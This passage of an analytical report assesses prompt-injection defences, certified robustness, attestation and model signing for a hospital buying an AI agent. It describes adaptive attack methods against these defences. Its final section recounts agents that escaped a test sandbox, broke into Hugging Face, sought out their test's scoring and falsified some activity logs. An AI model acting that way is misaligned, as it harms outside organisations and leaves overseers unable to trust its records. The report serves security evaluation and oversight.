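| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| RETA (He and colleagues' own) | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard's attack success rate rose tenfold under adaptive attacks, while the undefended model's stayed about the same. If the 40 cases had been easier to attack, the undefended model's rate should have risen too, unless the adaptive attacks were weaker on average. Of the seven existing defences, PIGuard did best against fixed attacks, so a buyer relying on that test would have picked it first. But it did worst against adaptive attacks, where it was no better than having no defence. The largest increases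 were all among the four defences that had done best against fixed attacks.

RETA, built by He and colleagues, is the exception. It trains the model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. This is sensible because an attacker who can rewrite an email still can't change that request. In RETA's worst result on Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). With so few cases, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

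The attacks may also have been too weak to test RETA properly. The most successful one was a search modelled on the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The version used by He and colleagues broke the undefended Qwen model in 57.5% of cases, whereas the original broke three of four undefended models in 96% to 100%. A small model may also lower the rate because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. So far, RETA has done very well in its developers' own tests, as the other defences had before outsiders attacked them.

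### The filter that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations, one of which had no defence. The task was narrow: a chatbot had three secrets in its standing instructions, such as an access code, and an attacking model posed as a user and tried to extract them. This attack is closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its services. The only other affiliation is the University of Michigan.

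The attacker sent ten messages per round and revised them after seeing the replies. Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions, and no message can change how it works. The five other single defences all failed within 300 rounds. Screening the input failed first, in round 39, and putting the security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions lasted longest, until round 277.

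The perfect score results partly from how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. They looked for exact matches with the secrets or with phrases from the instructions, and the filter blocked exact matches too. If the model had spelled out an access code letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it, as they acknowledge. They also report a total of 15,000 attacks but describe three runs of 5,000 attacks on each of two configurations, which would make 30,000.

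The conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke is also too strong. One configuration used every defence except the output filter. It leaked fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but none of the secrets. Its worst score was 0.10, and leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30. Several weak defences together did much better than any of them alone.

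An exact-match filter suits an access code, which never needs to appear in a reply. Patient records are harder to protect this way because the hospital bought the agent partly to write referrals that contain them. A filter would need a rule for which recipient may see which record. The next section covers such rules about what the agent may do.

### Gemini 4 Argon against a team of attackers

Models have improved since these defences appeared. According to Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by autumn 2026 fewer than 1% of the attacks transferred from Gray Swan's public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That figure alone does not show that developers have nearly solved prompt injection.

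Their study, published in November 2026, gives a less reassuring result. They wrote 100 new scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker could plant text in the last tool's reply and had to make the agent call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details, such as a particular blood pressure to record. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked in eight teams. They posted notes on a shared board, looked up the best attempts so far and had 320 tries in total per scenario.

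In this test, Gemini 4 Argon was attacked by another copy of itself and resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after the full budget. If every try had the same chance of success, the result after 150 tries would predict resistance in about 74% of scenarios at the end. The later tries therefore seem to have worked better than the earlier ones, which would be expected if the attackers were learning from each other. But with only 100 scenarios, a difference of eight percentage points is suggestive at most.

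Argon was still by far the most resistant of the seven models in the study. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10 scenarios under the full attack, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, held out in one each. Google was testing its own products and included no Claude or GPT models, so the study doesn't show that Argon is the most secure model available. However, Google published a result that makes its best model look worse than the competition figures do, which makes the study more credible.

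The under-1% and 34% failure rates come from very different tests. The competition attacks were older texts written against other models, while the new ones were developed against Argon itself. The goals also differed. Recording a blood pressure does no obvious harm, so a model that has learned to avoid dangerous actions would not refuse it on those grounds. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model follows planted instructions at all, and they note that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. They also switched off Google's safeguards outside the model.

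A smaller experiment in the same study suggests how much these choices matter. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences switched on, and it succeeded within 25 tries in 6 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark whose goals are mostly openly malicious. On the new scenarios, without the outside defences and with 150 tries, the same attacker had beaten the same model about 89% of the time. The two tests differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. A hospital whose agent ran with similar safeguards might do much better than the headline results suggest, at least against an attacker who gave up after 25 tries.

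### Why developers' figures are too favourable

Fixed lists of attacks are probably the biggest cause of the gap between claimed and demonstrated robustness, especially when developers build and test a defence with the same or similar lists. He and colleagues argue that most defences end up detecting what attacks usually look like. A filter that has learned to spot commands may miss the same request when the attacker phrases it as a description of something the team has already agreed. In the tests on Gemini, attackers often presented their own task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

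Adding fresh attacks to the training data doesn't necessarily fix this. He and colleagues tried it with an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker found a couple of approaches that worked and kept repeating them, so the defended model learned to resist little else. For one family of attacks it had not trained on, the attacks' success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Developers who train their models against automated attackers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, have to make sure those attackers keep finding different methods.

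Tests with small budgets also miss weaknesses. In Deep and colleagues' first test, of 250 attacks, the defence with rules at both ends of the instructions leaked at a rate of 0.4%, and the worst leak was trivial. A developer who stopped there could have reported a near-perfect result. In the longer test, almost nothing leaked for hundreds of rounds, and then, without warning, the attacker got nearly everything.

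Developers also test their own work, which can inflate the results even when they are honest. If a team tries ten versions of a filter on the same 400 attacks and publishes the best, some of that version's lead will be luck, and some will come from quirks of those 400 attacks. The team also decides when to stop attacking, and it is tempting to stop once the defence looks good. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that the people who propose a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and urges them to spend time trying to break it by hand.

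Papers that report attacks are also subject to publication bias, because breaking 12 defences is a striking result, while a team that tries for months and fails may publish nothing. Published attacks could therefore make defences in general look weaker than they are, although the particular defences that the researchers broke did fail.

### Whether the attackers were unrealistically strong

A supplier could reply that hardly any real attacker resembles the ones in these studies. The researchers often knew how a defence worked. The search attack had access to a filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and made hundreds of attempts without anybody blocking them. A criminal who emails the hospital may not learn what the agent did with the message.

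*The Attacker Moves Second* defends the assumption as normal in security research, where experts have long assumed that the enemy knows a system's design. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much effort it took to break. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. That is a fair standard for a researcher who claims to have solved the problem. A hospital also cares about the effort, since a thief who finds one target difficult may move on to another. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unskilled attackers.

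The studies contain some evidence about how much each advantage matters. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it. But the defence had already failed at 76%, and the people in the competition also lacked such knowledge. The number of attempts was often modest. When the search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, it typically needed 14 queries, and the highest median for any pairing of model and defence was 110, compared with the 1,000 available to the outsider in the hospital's security claim.

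For the newest model, the supplier's reply is stronger. Weaker attackers, including open-weight models that any criminal can download, almost never beat Argon within 150 tries. Hiding Argon's written reasoning also helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash won in 8 of 100 scenarios when it could read that reasoning and in none when it couldn't. A supplier can easily keep its agent's reasoning private, but it can't count on attackers remaining weak, because models as capable as Argon will probably become cheaper while the hospital may still be using the agent it bought this year.

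The hospital can't estimate an adaptive-test result by applying a standard discount to a fixed-test result, because the gap between them varies. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard went from 0% to 71% and Spotlighting from 28% to 99%, while on Qwen3-4B some defences hardly changed. The hospital needs both results because the fixed test is evidence about attackers who copy an old attack from the internet and send it to a thousand organisations, and the adaptive test is evidence about attackers who want this hospital's records and are prepared to work for them.

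That second attacker may be able to practise without contacting the hospital. If the supplier sells the same agent to anyone, the attacker can buy a copy, test several hundred emails on it and send the hospital only the one that worked. Blocking a sender after five suspicious messages would not stop this attack. The hospital should ask who can open a trial account, and whether the supplier would notice a customer using the trial to attack the agent.

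## Guarantees from mathematics, system design and hardware

Attack tests can't cover methods that none of the testers thought of, but some evidence doesn't depend on trying attacks. A mathematical proof can show that no sufficiently small change to a picture will alter a model's answer. A design can stop an agent from sending records to strangers, whatever the agent reads. A chip can prove which software a distant computer is running. Each guarantee covers only one property and holds only under certain assumptions, so a buyer needs to know what the property and assumptions are.

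### A proof about small changes to a picture

Suppose the hospital also buys a program that sorts photographs of skin into "refer" and "don't refer". It is an image classifier, the type of model whose early defences kept failing against adaptive attackers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a proof instead of another defence of that kind. Randomized smoothing wraps a classifier in a voting procedure:

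1. The program makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with standard deviation σ.
2. The original classifier labels every noisy copy.
3. The program returns the most common label, or declines to answer if the vote is too close.
4. From the votes, it calculates p_A, a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B, an upper bound on the chance of any other label.
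5. It then calculates the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The voting procedure gives the same answer for every picture less than a distance R from the photograph. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their colour values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

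Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker who alters the photograph only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the smallest share of the vote the winning label could keep, whatever the classifier, given the votes on the original cloud. With two labels, the winning label keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − *d*/σ) after a change of size *d*, where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, it keeps at least 63% of the vote after a change of size 1. The minimum falls to 50% at 1.16, where the guarantee ends. They also proved that nobody could certify a larger radius from these votes alone.

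This guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including methods nobody has invented yet. It doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it can be applied to large networks that other proof methods of the time couldn't handle. It holds only if the noise is really random and the program has estimated the votes well. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which kept the chance of certifying too large a radius to at most 0.1%. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took 110 seconds.

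The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet pictures. A picture counts as certified only if the answer is also correct.

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% as published, but probably 44% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The paper lists a σ of 0.5 for the third row, but the row probably comes from the noisier classifier with a σ of 1. At 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 1.9. More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

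A radius of 1.16 is small. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, that is about three-quarters of one level. An attacker could instead concentrate the change on a few pixels, but a sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each value by half the full range would produce a change of size 43 or so, far outside the radius.

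### Whether a certified answer is secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They mainly object that the program measures the radius from the picture it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose a doctored photograph gets the answer "don't refer" with a radius of 1.16. The certificate is correct, because no small further change would alter the answer, but the answer is wrong. They conclude that the existence of a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the input.

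Certificates don't measure accuracy. A classifier that gave every picture the same label with 75% of the vote would get a certificate for each one, with a radius of about 0.34 if σ were 0.5.

The main objection is partly right. The certificate can't show whether someone altered the picture, but it does show that any alteration smaller than 1.16 made no difference to the answer. Distance is the same in both directions, so if every picture within 1.16 of the received one gets "don't refer", an original within that distance would have got the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant if the attacker keeps within the certified distance.

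However, an attacker doesn't have to stay within the radius of 1.16. Changing every colour value by two brightness levels moves the picture a distance of about 3, and most people wouldn't notice. A doctored photograph can therefore be well outside the radius around the original and have a valid certificate of its own, so the objection holds in this example.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can use a different measure of distance from the certificate's, and they derive a conversion between the common measures. If an attacker limits the largest change to any single value, rather than the total distance, the attack is certain to fail only when that limit is at most R/√*d*, where *d* is now the number of values in the picture. This is again three-quarters of a brightness level. Rotating a photograph slightly can also change thousands of values a lot, although the picture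 looks almost the same to a person.

Smoothing doesn't detect data poisoning either. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so a classifier with a back door can get certificates as large as those of a clean one.

Publishing certificates can help attackers, because they can skip searching within the radius around a picture. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access. A supplier could still publish overall results, like those in the table, without returning a radius with every answer.

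Their broader worry is that the word "guaranteed" will lead buyers to neglect other protections, which they call security theatre. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is likely. They leave how users interpret certificates to future research, so this is a plausible concern rather than a finding. Precise wording would reduce the risk. For example, sellers could replace "certified robust", which nobody can check, with a checkable security claim such as "The answer will not change if the picture changes by less than 1.16."

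A stranger who emails the hospital's AI agent can write anything in the message. Researchers have developed certificates for text, but these cover only a limited number of edits, and a planted instruction can be a whole new paragraph. The hospital needs a guarantee that holds whatever the email contains.

### A design that keeps instructions apart from data

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Websites inserted visitors' text into database commands, so a visitor could type text that the database treated as part of the command. The solution was to set the command's structure before inserting the text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain that this is harder with language models because ordinary language, unlike database commands, has no grammar that separates instructions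 from data. They argue that the separation therefore has to come from outside the model.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, provides such a separation. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he has seen that claims strong guarantees.

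Suppose a doctor tells the hospital's agent, "Send Dr Lee the blood results she asked for in her last email." With CaMeL, the agent would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives the doctor's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, find the patient's name and the reply address, fetch the results, and send them.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the name and address. If the email also contains an order to forward ten patient files, this model has no means of doing so.
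3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and anything calculated from that value inherits the tags.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against rules written in ordinary code. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the doctor.

The tags and rules fix a weakness in Willison's original proposal. An attacker who couldn't change the plan might still trick the second model into extracting the wrong address, and the agent would then send the results to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address has a tag showing that it came from an email, so a rule can stop the agent from sending records there unless the hospital already trusts the address.

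CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan and that no action breaks the rules. The text can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program follows. The guarantee doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker words the text, which is why *The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke 12 other defences, left designs of this type out of its tests.

But the guarantee holds only if the doctor's request is trustworthy, the tags and rules are correct, and the interpreter has no exploitable bugs. If the doctor pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planning model treats that text as the doctor's own.

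Keeping instructions and data apart also has drawbacks. On the public agent benchmark AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues also report that its models took in about 2.8 times as much input and produced about 2.7 times as much output. For the hospital, that could mean a higher bill and slower answers.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

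CaMeL restricts an agent's actions but does not ensure that what it writes is true. An email could cause the second model to summarise an alarming test result as normal. The agent would then give the doctor a false summary without taking any forbidden action. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from the system's aims.

Information can also leak without anyone sending it directly. If a plan opens an outside web page only for patients with a certain diagnosis, the page's owner could work out the diagnosis from the visit without receiving the record. Leaks of this kind are called side channels, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two of them against their own system.

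Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. The agent can leak records if the rules are too loose, but making them too strict means it keeps asking for permission. Willison worries that people who have to approve too many actions will start saying yes to everything. A busy doctor might approve a strange address because the last 30 requests were harmless.

Another gap is that CaMeL checks actions when they are about to happen, so it can't easily enforce a rule that something must happen eventually. The hospital might want every abnormal result to reach a doctor before the agent finishes, but an agent that forgot one would never trigger a check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before the agent acts. It turns the plan into a map of possible steps and searches every path for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns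 that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gave orders to a database agent and a messaging agent. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outsider.

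The planted instruction didn't change the database agent's plan or the coordinator's. But the coordinator put the summary, including the instruction, into its order to the messaging agent, which treated the whole order as a request from its user and sent the data to both Julie and the outsider. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about data, but rules based on tags would probably not have helped, because the messaging agent had no record that part of its order came from the database.

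The researchers give every agent separate channels for orders and data, and pass the tags between agents. They compared the arrangements on an extended version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent individually, and none with separate channels. Because the attacks were a fixed set, the zero is weaker evidence than the design itself, in which an agent plans before receiving any untrusted text and so can't take orders from that text.

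The study also suggests that CaMeL reduces task completion less with better models. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent cut the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels lowered the share for those two by less than one further point. If the hospital's supplier divides the work between a records agent and an email agent, the hospital should ask how text passes from one to the other.

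### Rules that change during a task

An agent can't fully plan some tasks in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list.

Progent is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. A language model writes the agent's initial permissions based on the user's request. In one example, these permissions let the agent search only for Alice's email. In the list she emailed, Alice asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post messages there. An automated logic checker then determines whether the new rules would allow any actions that the old ones did not.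 Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but any expansion needs approval.

Progent guarantees that an agent's permitted actions never increase without approval. If a planted instruction leads the model to conclude that the agent should also email an outsider, somebody can refuse the expansion. The guarantee offers little protection if the approver is careless or the operator has set Progent to approve every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of permission changes in their AgentDojo tests needed approval, which might keep the approver from tiring. In those tests, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

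Progent checks which tool an agent calls and with what arguments, but it doesn't track where those arguments came from. If the agent is allowed to email a particular doctor, a planted instruction could make it send that doctor the wrong patient's results.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack they had written by hand to defeat it. The attack described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get the model writing the permissions to allow it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the test three times.

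| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one on average. The percentages are consistent with 17 successes for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one, in 336 banking and Slack attempts over the three runs. Those runs repeated the same tasks, so they aren't independent evidence. The attacks failed on the office tasks even without a defence, so those tasks don't test Progent.

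Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack's gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. If so, the lower figure may reflect a weaker attack rather than a strong defence. They call their test one small data point, using a weak model and a single attack template, and say it has not been peer-reviewed. They did not try an automatically optimised attack, or one that used only permitted actions. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, so their caveats are more convincing than their favourable result.

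In the test with the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

### When the agent has to learn what to do next

AgentDojo may make designs based on an advance plan look more practical than they are. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). That paper introduces 60 tasks that all require this, and in which some outside instructions are helpful, such as an instruction on a web page to log in before paying. The table gives the results for two of the models tested.

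| Model | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 52% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Progent | 25% | 1.6% |

CaMeL's perfect security score here is worthless to a buyer because the agent completed no tasks. Li and colleagues explain that CaMeL's fixed program can't handle steps that become apparent only later. A better planning model might anticipate more possibilities, but it couldn't plan for an unpredictable instruction.

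However, Li and colleagues chose every task to be difficult in this way, so the 0% figure doesn't represent normal office work. Before choosing a design, the hospital should sort its own tasks by whether their steps are predictable, as they are for "Draft a referral from this patient's record". For a less predictable task, such as "Deal with whatever the laboratory asks for", the agent could prepare a reply and leave a member of staff to send it.

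### Proof of which software is running

CaMeL's guarantee helps the hospital only if the supplier's servers actually run CaMeL. A test of release 4.2 has the same limitation, because the supplier could replace that release the next day. Remote attestation is designed to solve this problem.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is one example. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. Put simply, Apple's security documentation describes the following process:

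1. Each server contains a chip with a secret key that never leaves it, and Apple certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the software. This is a short number calculated from the software, which for practical purposes changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The chip signs a statement linking the fingerprint to an encryption key that belongs to the server.
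4. The customer's phone checks the signature and looks up the fingerprint in a public log, where Apple can add entries but can't secretly remove them.
5. If the fingerprint is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Otherwise, it sends the server nothing.

Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it, releases the source code of some security-related parts, and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks. Without the published software, a matching fingerprint would only show which program the server ran, not how it worked. Apple's promise to delete a request after answering it depends on how the software works. Attestation lets a researcher who has checked the published version know that customers' phones are using that version.

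The guarantee is that a chip with a genuine key has reported this fingerprint. A customer who relies on it assumes that the manufacturer protected the keys, that the chip measures software correctly, and that nobody can change the software undetected after it is measured. The customer also has to trust the chip's designer. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the log, so a customer who didn't trust Apple at all would gain less than one who worried only about an intruder or a dishonest employee.

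Attestation shows which software a server is running, but not whether that software is safe. If release 4.2 of a hospital's AI agent obeys instructions hidden in emails, the agent can send patient records to a thief even though the server's attestation is correct. Attestation is useful when another party has tested or audited that release, because it shows that the hospital is running the version they examined. It would also reveal that the supplier had switched to release 4.3, which an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate wouldn't show.

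The hospital should ask what the fingerprint includes. A supplier might measure the operating system but not the model's weights, the agent's standing instructions or the rules about who may receive a record. Any of these could then change without altering the fingerprint. If the agent uses another company's model, the hospital also needs proof from that company's servers, because the supplier's attestation doesn't cover them.

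### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Some Intel and AMD processors are meant to keep data secret even from the computer's owner. In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on these processors, in which someone with access to the server connects a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000. The processors encrypt their memory, but the encryption did not stop an attacker from learning from repeated patterns or putting old data back.

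Some of the researchers recovered the secret keys that processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge a proof that a server is running approved software when it isn't. One team also showed how to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which depended on the processor beside them. The researchers didn't attack Apple's servers.

Intel and AMD responded that they did not design these protections to withstand physical attacks of this type. They advised customers to control physical access to their machines, and neither promised a fix for existing processors. Their position is consistent, because a security claim has to state which attacker it covers. But it is a problem for buyers, since cloud companies advertise the technology as protection from the cloud company itself, whose staff can open the servers.

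Attestation therefore remains useful against a remote intruder, who can't attach a device to the memory. To assess the risk of a physical attack, the hospital should ask where the servers are, who can open them and whether anyone would notice if they were opened. For Private Cloud Compute, Apple says that it photographs components during manufacture, fits servers with tamper switches and has an outside observer watch some of the checks. These measures make a physical attack harder, but the customer has to rely on Apple and the observer to carry them out.

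### Signatures on model files

Model signing lets a supplier that downloads an open model check whether anyone has tampered with the file on the way. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a signing tool developed with companies including Google and Nvidia.

The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint of every file in the model, including the weights, and puts the fingerprints in a list. The publisher signs the list with a private key or a short-lived certificate linked to an online account. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the fingerprints and check the signature. If an attacker has replaced the weights on a download site, the fingerprints won't match those in the signed list.

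A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these files. A buyer can rely on it only if the holder kept the key or account secure and the buyer knows whose signature to expect. A criminal can use their own key to create a valid signature for a malicious model. Anyone who takes over the publisher's account may be able to sign files in the publisher's name, although a public log of signatures can help the publisher discover this.

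Signing also can't detect anything that went wrong before the signature. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher may unknowingly sign a model with a back door, and every customer's check will succeed. Old signatures remain valid, so an attacker might persuade a supplier to install an old model with a weakness that the publisher has fixed in a newer version. The supplier needs to check the version as well as the signature.

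A signature check also can't detect changes made after it. If the supplier checks a file on Monday and an intruder replaces it on Tuesday, the signature offers no protection unless the server checks again. Attestation can help if the fingerprint covers both the software that makes this check and the model it loads. The hospital could ask the supplier to list each release's fingerprint next to its attack tests, and could set its own system to refuse any server whose fingerprint isn't on the list.

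## How the incidents of 2026 damaged trust

In 2026, AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. This risk differs from the hospital's concern so far, which has been attackers getting into its agent. The affected organisations had never agreed to rely on the security of the tests, and some didn't notice the intrusion. Investigators later found out what several of the companies involved knew at the time, so the incidents are useful for checking developers' claims about their own security.

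### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems before it decides what safeguards they need. For these tests, it switches off some safeguards and instead runs the agents on machines that should have no open route to the internet. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was also relying on this isolation without knowing it. OpenAI (2026) called the test setup a "highly isolated environment" in its first public statement about the attack, on 21 July.

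The evidence that the environment was isolated was mainly how OpenAI had configured it, and by July OpenAI also had evidence that it wasn't isolated. OpenAI's agents first escaped to the internet on 26 May, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to, and exchanging messages with other agents through an improvised message board.

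On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the agents using a message board there too, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

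OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. What one team saw in May had still not reached the people who needed it six weeks later. An auditor who asked whether OpenAI monitored its test environment would have found that it did. The alerts on 27 June and 5 July were both correct, but people responded to them poorly.

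The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible or whether the attack had affected customers' data. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on the company's site. By then Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. It had also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

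OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started the investigation that led to its own agents. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, so the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

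OpenAI told the public quickly, the next day, but this was 56 days after its agents had first escaped to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What outside investigators could check

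The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said in July that the agents broke in to obtain the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

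METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, but METR stated that OpenAI had made no removals important to METR's conclusions other than those noted in the report. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

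OpenAI chose the scope of METR and Redwood's study, and left out the earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The study covered how the agents behaved, so only OpenAI has explained why staff let a test continue on 27 June. For anyone deciding whether to trust the company, the decision to continue matters at least as much as what the agents did afterwards.

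Some agents had also falsified parts of their own activity records. METR found this in about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. Auditors and incident investigators depend on these records, so a developer now has to show that its agents couldn't have altered them.

OpenAI has since removed the compromised service from the environment where the attack began, restricted internet access and expanded automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity, a rule that directly addresses the mistake of 27 June.

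OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is little evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI had already studied this attack and says it used its findings to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Testing a defence on a fixed list of old attacks has the same limitation. METR and Redwood did not check the claim, because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

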